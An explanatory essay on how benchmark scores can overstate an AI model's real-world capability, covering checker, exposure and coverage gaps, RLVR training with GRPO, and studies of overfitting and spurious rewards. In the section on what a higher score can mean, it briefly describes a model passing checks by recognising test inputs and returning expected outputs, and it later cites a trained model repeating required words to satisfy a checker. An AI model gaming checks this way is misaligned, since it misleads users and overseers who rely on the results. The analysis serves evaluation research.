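# Easily checked tasks and everyday use: why benchmark gains can overstate what an AI model can do

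## Checkable tasks, everyday use and the three gaps between them

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then trains it further to carry out requests. A prompt is the text a person gives the model, such as a question, an instruction, or a long document followed by an instruction. Current models also use other software to run code, search the web and edit files, often through many steps without help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

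That variety makes models hard to compare, so the people who build, buy or regulate them rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match between the model's answer and a stored one. The program or rule that marks the result is the checker.

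A buyer who reads that a new model has gained 20 points on a benchmark usually wants to know how much better it will be at her own work. That work may consist of letters, plans, advice, or code that colleagues will have to maintain for years, and no program can grade most of it. The model's improvement at this work is often smaller than its gain on the benchmark.

### From answer keys to results that take years

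A task is verifiable, or checkable, if a program can quickly and cheaply mark its result right or wrong. Some tasks fit this definition better than others.

Tasks with exact answers are the clearest example of easily checked tasks. GSM8K comes with an answer key, so a program can check thousands of solutions in moments, but it checks only the final answers. Fodor (2025) makes this point in *Line Goes Up?* about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Every answer is a number, so the benchmark does not score the reasoning.

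Software tests are small programs that run a new piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the correct result. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, includes a typical example in which the task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The human author had written 26 test cases for it. One checks that the function returns "hel" when given the word "hello" and told to take the first three characters. Such tests catch many errors, but only in the behavior they check. METR gives documentation as an example of what they miss, since it is hard to write a test case for whether an explanation is clear.

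A mathematician or a model writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Acceptance establishes the theorem as written, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind.

When tasks are harder to check, the mark begins to depend on judgement. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring open-ended work. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, uses an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria per task because general rule-based checkers could not mark the answers reliably. One criterion is whether the response gives a film's documented production budget as either of two stated figures. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's work, decides whether each criterion is met. Two other models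 agreed with the chosen judge more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that models interpret the criteria similarly, but weaker evidence that an expert would interpret them the same way.

Expert opinion takes longer to collect but is more informative. Greg Burnham describes how the International Mathematical Olympiad uses it, in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that builds its own benchmarks. Two judges mark each written proof against an extensive rubric, which they revise as unexpected solutions turn up. In what is usually called holistic grading, an expert judges a piece of work by everything its user needs from it rather than by a list of separate points.

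Even an expert has to wait to find out whether some answers are right. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test on a general population. Much ordinary advice, such as advice on careers or investments, also takes a long time to check.

Being easy to check is different from being easy to do. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, while fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. People can also make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key.

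### Why tests and training lean the same way

Cost explains much of the preference for checkable tasks. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), turning an existing exam into a benchmark is mostly a solved problem for multiple-choice questions but expensive for everything else, because proofs, essays and translations need a grader. METR lists the attractions of automatic scoring for software as reusable tests that run quickly and need no human review. Automatic scoring is also repeatable. A program will give the same answer the same mark next year, so models released months apart are held to the same standard, which no one can promise with a panel of reviewers.

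Among the benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 13.0% used human ratings. Model judges have since made open-ended grading cheaper, but they have known biases towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from their own family of models. Tom Adamczewski, a benchmark developer at Epoch AI, says in the Epoch AI podcast that human grading used to be out of the question when a benchmark had a thousand items, but could make sense for a test with a single large output that already costs tens of thousands of dollars to produce.

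Training a model requires marking far more answers than testing it does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those a checker marked correct. The tasks are usually in mathematics and code, as *The State Of LLMs 2025* notes, though developers can extend the method to other fields.

Tests and training therefore draw on the same kind of task. Wei's essay names five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a checker can mark a solution in seconds, it can mark many at once, its marks closely track real quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Wei says virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four. He also proposes a "law" that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. That is a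 bold extrapolation, but the overlap between benchmarks and training tasks does not depend on it. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, Andrej Karpathy wrote that he had lost much of his trust in benchmark scores, because benchmarks are verifiable almost by construction and developers can therefore train on very similar tasks.

Benchmark gains can overstate what a model can do even when nobody cheats. Bean and colleagues observe that when a whole field works to improve one score, it keeps the techniques that suit that particular test.

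### The exposure gap, the checker gap and the coverage gap

The items, the marker, and the kind of task all change between a published score and a buyer's experience. It helps to change these three things one at a time.

Let T be the public test items, Q a set of newly written items of the same kind, and P the requests of real use. Let g be the checker's mark on a piece of work, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let u be the mark of a competent judge, 1 if she would accept the work and 0 if not. E_T[g] is then the average checker's mark on the public items, which is the published score, and E_P[u] is the share of real requests on which the judge would accept the result. The difference between them splits as follows:

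E_T[g] − E_P[u] = (E_T[g] − E_Q[g]) + (E_Q[g] − E_Q[u]) + (E_Q[u] − E_P[u])

The first gap is the exposure gap, which is how much a model's score drops when new items of the same kind replace the public ones. Its best-known cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers.

The middle bracket is the checker gap. For the same items, it measures how much more often the checker accepts work than a competent person would.

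The last gap, the coverage gap, is the difference in quality between the tested kind of task and the whole range of real use. It depends on prompt coverage, which is how much of the range of people's real requests the test represents. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) discusses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Lee writes that this measure, like most benchmarks, uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas workplace tasks depend on other tasks and their goals shift along the way. The gap can exist even within a single subject. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a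 model handles large numbers.

E_Q[g] and E_Q[u] each appear in the equation once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the equality would hold for any numbers. The equation is therefore not evidence that any of the gaps exists, but an evaluator can use it to decide which averages to measure. The order of the steps is partly a choice. One could change the tasks first and the marker last, but that would require E_P[g], the checker's average mark on real requests, and most of those requests have no checker.

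In practice, u has to mean acceptance throughout, because a model can meet most rubric items without producing acceptable work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organisation's own work and found that the leading models met 65% of the rubric items on average. They also wrote that every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a human had submitted it. By that standard, the acceptance rate was 0%.

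The other is the number of attempts. Some benchmarks report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. This is never lower than the single-attempt score, but a user benefits from the extra attempts only if she can tell which one is right. When the work is hard to check, finding the right one may take most of the effort.

Any of the three terms can be negative. New items may happen to be easier than the public ones. Real requests may be easier than test items, as they surely are when the benchmark consists of olympiad problems and the user wants an email shortened. A checker can also be too strict. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests models that operate live software services, and human annotators reviewed all 750 of one model's results. They agreed with the automatic grader in 74% of all cases and in about 95% of the cases the grader had passed, so most of the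 disagreement was over work it had failed. If every mark is a plain pass or fail, then the annotators would have accepted between 18 and 26 percentage points more of the work than the grader did.

### An invented example with two models

The numbers in this table are made up. They describe an old model and its successor, each with four averages, in percent.

| Measure | Old model | New model | Change |
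|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's mark on public items, E_T[g] | 62 | 82 | +20 |
| Checker's mark on new items, E_Q[g] | 60 | 76 | +16 |
| Expert acceptance on new items, E_Q[u] | 42 | 55 | +13 |
| Expert acceptance across real use, E_P[u] | 34 | 40 | +6 |
| Exposure gap | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Checker gap | 18 | 21 | +3 |
| Coverage gap | 8 | 15 | +7 |

The developer announces a gain of 20 points, but only 6 of those points are a gain in real use. Of the other 14, 4 come from a wider exposure gap, 3 from a wider checker gap and 7 from a wider coverage gap. The successor is still the better model on every line of the table.

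The checker gap is the largest of the three for both models, but it inflates the gain the least. Had it stayed at 18, it would not have inflated the gain at all. A benchmark with a constant gap overstates how good each model is but not the improvement, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high still measures weight loss correctly. A gap inflates a gain only if it grows from one model to the next. If the gaps shrink in total, the benchmark understates the progress. Evidence that a benchmark is flawed, even badly flawed, is therefore not enough to show that a particular gain on it is hollow. Someone also has to measure the gap for both models.

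There are reasons to expect the gap between benchmark scores and general ability to grow. Fodor draws a parallel with IQ tests, where coaching on one component raises the score on that component but makes the test a poorer predictor of performance on other tasks. He thinks the effect is probably stronger in language models, because developers can fit a model to a task far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a pupil. The argument makes a growing gap plausible but doesn't estimate its size, and it isn't enough on its own to support his overall conclusion that benchmark scores should not serve as a reliable indicator of general ability.

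The change in the exposure gap is also hard to measure precisely because it depends on four averages. If each average were based on 100 items and the four were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 9 points, more than double the 4 points in the example. Reducing it to 1 point would take roughly 8,000 items per average. Giving both models the same items reduces the error somewhat. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

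### "General capability" needs a stated range of use

The formula's result depends on P, which someone has to choose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a competent judge accepts a model's work on 70% of coding requests and 30% of requests for advice. For a user who sends four coding requests for every request for advice, E_P[u] is 62. For a user with the reverse ratio, it is 38. Both numbers are correct, and the model has no single score for general capability until someone decides which requests count and how much weight each gets.

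The choice of tasks matters because models are not equally good at everything. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues called models' performance "jagged" because leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. The choice can even reverse a ranking. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167).

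Benchmark makers choose which kinds of work to test, and some say so openly. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) set out to build the best measure of general agentic capabilities, but left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields such as chip design and finance. That may be a sensible choice of tasks for an investor, but an insurance company would not learn much from the benchmark about its own claims department.

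One reply is that the choice of range matters less than it seems, because scores on very different benchmarks rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) takes this pattern seriously but leaves its cause open. Models may have an underlying general ability, something like IQ in people, or developers may be buying training data for one field after another, so that scores rise together because the training effort covers many fields. The two explanations differ over transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. If there is a common factor, a gain on tested tasks would be some evidence about untested ones, but if developers are improving each field separately, the fields they bought no data for might not improve. The correlation among benchmarks cannot settle this by itself, because the requests in question are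 mostly ones that benchmarks leave out.

Loose naming hides the problem. In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell objected to headlines that treated a high score on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" as superhuman reading comprehension. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, researchers also often report benchmark results as though they were general capabilities. Psychologists have argued over the same point for decades. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) summarises Samuel Messick's 1989 account, in which validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement to a particular interpretation and use. A score can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another.

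Careful readers disagree about how much a benchmark score shows beyond the test items. In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham argues that the only safe conclusion from a high score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is that the model can answer other self-contained questions of that sort. Adamczewski accepts this but doubts that anyone can say exactly what counts as the same sort. He admits that in 2020 he would have expected far larger economic effects from a model that got half of the GPQA questions right. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 workplace tasks, describes its tasks as abstractions of work patterns, not a representative sample of any organisation's work, and asks readers to interpret its results for four industries only as performance within that set. A buyer who wants to make a broader claim has to define the range of tasks it covers, such as every request her office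 sent to a model last quarter, and then have someone competent judge a random sample of the results.

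## How training on checkable tasks raises test scores

RLVR repeats a short training cycle many thousands of times. Much of the published research uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose arithmetic is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One round of GRPO

The program draws a task, such as a mathematics problem with a stored answer, and runs the model on it several times. The model chooses each word partly at random, so the attempts differ. The checker gives every attempt a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, m is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation, the advantage of attempt i is

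A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Finally, the program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. An advantage further from zero produces a larger change.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rarer.

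If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the task, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same is true if all eight succeed. GRPO therefore works on tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

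Training also assigns the same advantage to every step of an attempt, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right answer becomes more probable along with the answer.

### From Tülu 3 to the models of 2026

Before RLVR, developers trained language models by reinforcement learning with rewards from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives a short history of the change. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO needs roughly half the memory and computing of PPO, an older method, because it does without an extra network that is typically as large as the model itself. Later in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, an open set of training methods that helped to establish the name RLVR. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed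 that a model could develop long step-by-step reasoning from verifiable rewards without worked examples to copy.

Developers still use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2026. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (August 2026) describes it as a standard component of language model training. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, first on examples and then with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and merges the specialists into one model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used verifiable rewards to train its model to use software tools.

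But checkers no longer supply all the rewards. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined them with scores the model gave its own work using a rubric. The companies with the strongest closed models disclose much less, so outsiders can't tell what share of those models' training depends on checkers.

### Five things a higher score can mean

Suppose a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rises from 60% to 75% after a run of RLVR. The most welcome explanation is that the model has learned a new skill. That should help wherever people need the skill, but it may or may not transfer to tasks such as writing letters or giving legal advice.

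Training on checkable tasks may make a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, rather than teach it new abilities. For someone who asks once and uses the answer, greater reliability is just as useful as a new ability on tasks of that kind.

Some of the 15 points may come from the test's format. A checker that looks for the final answer inside a box marks a correct answer wrong if it is written anywhere else, so a model that starts using the box scores higher without getting better at mathematics. This change helps only users whose own software needs the answer in the same box.

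The developer may also have chosen training tasks on the subjects the benchmark is known to cover. The model may really improve on those subjects, but its score then overstates its progress on the subjects the benchmark leaves out.

Finally, the model may have found a way to pass the check without doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This doesn't help users, and it may do considerable harm to those who trust the result.

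A benchmark score combines all of these effects. Researchers have tried to separate them in experiments, mostly on small open models that a university can afford to train.

### New skill or steadier skill

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes better use of old ones. They measured pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators usually draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

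pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. For the group of eight with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

A large k gives credit for problems that the model rarely solves. A problem that it solves 1% of the time scores 0.01 on pass@1 but 0.92 on pass@256. Yue and colleagues reasoned that if RLVR had taught the model new skills, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model (the same model before RLVR), even when both get hundreds of attempts.

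"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compares base models with versions trained on checkable tasks. It measures pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The mathematics tests used six benchmarks, with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion. Other tests covered code and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

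Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while its pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend what their models could solve. The gain from RLVR is still real for someone who asks only once.

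The first objection was that a base model given hundreds of tries at a problem with a numerical answer may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if a model judge also accepted its reasoning. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outscored its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also proved that the training algorithm, GRPO, favours sound reasoning on average, provided such reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

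Guessing probably explains part of the mathematics results, but it can't easily explain all of them. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. The programming evidence conflicts, though, since Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

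Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) replied more directly in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles based on an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots, and they invented a programming notation for the solutions so that no model could have seen it before. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in one family within 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed, and later switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

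This result refutes any general claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model can do, but it required carefully staged training and involved only one family of puzzles. In the same team's transfer tests, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of them, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

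Cai and colleagues got a similar improvement on ordinary mathematics with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Over three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what each model could solve, trained it on 20 worked solutions from a stronger model, and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Training on the worked solutions is a small amount of distillation, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to reinforcement learning. The result for plain RLVR agrees with what Yue and colleagues found.

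New skills may be hard to distinguish from improvements in old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at the small steps that make up a long solution. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It has less than a 1% chance of finding the whole solution in 256 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds on about one attempt in five. The model could already do each step some of the time, but the user now has a model that can solve a problem it effectively could not solve before.

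It is less settled whether models learn to combine separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often lifted accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills at once. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models learned new combinations if they had already mastered the individual skills. In an experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had mastered the individual skills improved at long chains of problems only if its earlier training had included some short chains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at pass@128 only when the training tasks were hard for the model but not out of its reach. The effect of RLVR depends heavily on what the model could already do, so knowing that a model was trained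 with RLVR is not enough to tell whether a gain reflects new skill.

### Scores that rise on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the rule for giving rewards between runs. They tested it on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| An attempt earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
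|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them. Correct rewards raised its score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

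Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that any training might strengthen, and found that the model often reasoned by writing Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 90% or more. This increase can't fully explain the gain from random rewards. If every answer had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, little more than half of that gain.

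Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of how GRPO limits the amount a single update can change the probability of each piece of text. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues show that this limit works unevenly and favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen's habits happened to help on the test. Llama and OLMo models had different habits, and random or wrong rewards mostly left their scores flat or lowered them.

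Other researchers doubted that the gains were as large as they looked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly. Better prompts, a few sample answers or a higher length limit could have produced much of the improvement without any training, and in those cases the model had mostly learned how to take the test.

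Researchers also disagree about whether memorisation explains the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces changes inside the model and interprets them as a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the limit on updates and to how varied the model's output is, and argues that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. Shao and colleagues reported results on AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ended. Rewards that did not depend on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better. Memorisation of the older problems could explain this pattern, but so could a habit that happens to suit MATH-500 better than AIME.

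In a reported gain, the starting score is as open to doubt as the final one. The developer should have tested the old model with a good prompt and the right answer format.

These experiments are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Results on Qwen did not carry over even to Llama models of similar size and age. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 50 times as many as the largest model in the mathematics tests by Yue and colleagues, although it uses only 49 billion of them at a time. Leading developers also train on long tasks with software tools, which Yue and colleagues named as a possible way past the limits they found. The arithmetic of all-failed groups is the same for models of any size, but researchers would have to test a large model to learn how often it fails every attempt.

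### Twenty-five kinds of instruction, then fifty-eight more

Training aimed at a known test is easier to see with IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. It has 541 prompts, each with up to three requirements that a short program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear. All the requirements come from 25 templates. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often create training data for this skill, and that the developers of one model, Nemotron-4 340B, built theirs from IFEval's own list of requirements.

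Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new kinds of requirement and made them into a second benchmark, IFBench. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

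The researchers call this overfitting, which means that a model has adapted to particular examples and not to the general skill. Overfitting surely explains some of the 53.5-point gap between Tülu's two scores. But the researchers also set out to make the new requirements challenging, and a model with no special training might score lower on them too. The gap therefore reflects both overfitting and difficulty, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

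"Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" also reports the results of training an earlier version of Tülu 3 with RLVR on IFEval's requirements and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, so practice on a wider range of requirements did help with unfamiliar ones. But its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge rates answers to general requests.

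One of the outputs they print shows what can go wrong. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required an answer of at least 972 words that included several specified words. The model printed the specified words again and again. A program that checks only the length and the specified words would accept this output.

Adding a second reward for general answer quality brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, erasing most of the improvement on unfamiliar requirements. A buyer who saw only the 11-point rise on IFEval would not have known about the changes in the other two scores.

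According to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark, IFBench's requirements apply to the whole response, whereas people often want to change only one part, such as making the second paragraph shorter. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many requirements people really set are hard for a program to check and that some of their own requirements in IFBench seem contrived.

### When unseen questions are no longer a hard test

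Developers usually train on one set of problems and test on another, so that a model can't score well by remembering answers. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how informative this separation still is. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and a second copy directly on its test problems, then gave both the test. They measured how far the first copy scored below the second, as a fraction of the second copy's score.

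With reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same on the MATH benchmark whether it trained on the training problems or on the test itself. Its score rose from 68.8% to 74.8% with the training problems and to 74.4% with the test. Supervised training, in which the model imitates given solutions, left a much larger difference. The model scored 42.0% after training on the training problems and 64.2% after training on the test. Both scores are below the original 68.8%, so supervised training had damaged the model and makes a poor comparison.

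Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions no longer measure generalisation after reinforcement learning. The same results also fit a more optimistic reading, in which a reward of 1 or 0 gives the model very little information about any one answer, so it has little to memorise, and what it learns works equally well on new problems of the same kind. However, a broadly useful skill and a habit that only suits this style of problem would both produce good scores on unseen questions.

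To tell them apart, the researchers trained a model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems in wording and content than the one before. The gain over the untrained model was 17.5 points on the most similar set, then 0.75, 0, −1.25 and −2.5 on the others. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the disappearance of the gain than for the negative results, since 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80. Chen and colleagues, however, take the negative results as a sign that narrow training does harm.

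The researchers had made the training narrow on purpose, and commercial developers use far more varied tasks. Variety should help, as it did with the instructions in IFBench. The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, even though the two groups' average scores over the whole benchmark were nearly the same. Developers who publish scores by difficulty and subject give buyers a much better idea of where a gain comes from.

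### Ease of checking as a forecast

If training works best where checking is easy, one might be able to predict which tasks AI will master, as Jason Wei argues in the essay that proposed a "law" about tasks that are solvable and easy to verify. The five properties he lists correspond closely to the steps of GRPO. Agreement about what a good solution is makes it possible to write the reward rule. Fast checking and checking many answers at once allow the huge number of rounds that training needs. If the marks track real quality, the updates push the model in the right direction. And if the checker can rank solutions, a group of failures still contains better and worse attempts, so their advantages are no longer all zero. In the robot puzzles, for example, the model started learning only when it received partial credit.

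Wei's argument is a good guide to where developers can apply RLVR, and it explains why benchmark scores tend to rise quickly. It is weaker as a forecast because it covers only "solvable" tasks. In September 2025 every model that Sun and colleagues tested failed their hardest robot puzzles, which a program can check instantly. Wei can reply that models will eventually solve them, but then no failure to date could count as evidence against the law. The effect of easy checking is also difficult to separate from that of commercial interest. Developers put great effort into programming both because tests exist and because customers pay for it, and either reason would lead to rapid progress.

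The law is also consistent with progress on tasks that are hard to check, which may improve through transfer or through training with rubrics.

In late 2025 a forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, made a similar argument about METR's time horizon. Frontier models that year had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most tasks longer than a minute came from a collection whose subjects METR had described publicly. Many of the one-to-four-hour tasks were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training machine learning models. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate practice tasks on those subjects, and solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen the measured horizon.

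The post argues that developers have their own reasons to work on these subjects, so the suite measures exactly what they are trying to improve. It does not accuse anyone of deliberately targeting the suite. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that developers have an opportunity to raise scores this way. The post has no experiment in which someone trains a model on such tasks and measures the change in its horizon.

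People from METR replied in the comments. One fitted a different curve to METR's results and still found exponential growth, which refutes the post's suggestion that the choice of curve creates the trend. A co-author of the original time-horizon paper disagreed with some of the post's claims but put the small number and limited range of tasks near the top of his own list of reasons people misread the measure. Another commenter pointed to METR's published uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

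The complaint concerns the suite as it stood in 2025, but the same opportunity exists whenever a benchmark's subjects are public. A model trained on hundreds of cybersecurity contests may well be better at cybersecurity. It would probably do well on newly written contests too, so an evaluator would have to test it on other subjects to find out how narrow the improvement was.

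## Comparing what a benchmark covers with what the model is used for

An evaluator can find out which subjects a benchmark leaves out by comparing its test items with a record of what people ask the model to do. This doesn't require running the model.

She starts by writing down the claim in full, including the range of use it covers. For example, she expands "The new model is 20 points better" to "The new model is 20 points better at the work our claims department gives it," so she knows to collect that department's requests. She draws a random sample of them, sorts the sampled requests and the test items into the same categories, and calculates the share of requests in categories with no test items.

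Suppose an insurer's claims department samples 1,000 of its requests, and the benchmark has 500 items. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of request | Requests, out of 1,000 | Test items, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to customers | 400 | 0 |
| Summaries of case files | 250 | 0 |
| Advice on disputed claims | 200 | 0 |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 100 | 100 |
| Code | 50 | 400 |

The benchmark has no items for 85% of the requests, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The new model may also have improved at letters and summaries, but this benchmark provides no direct evidence of that. It also gives code too much weight, since code makes up four fifths of the test but only a third of the requests the test covers.

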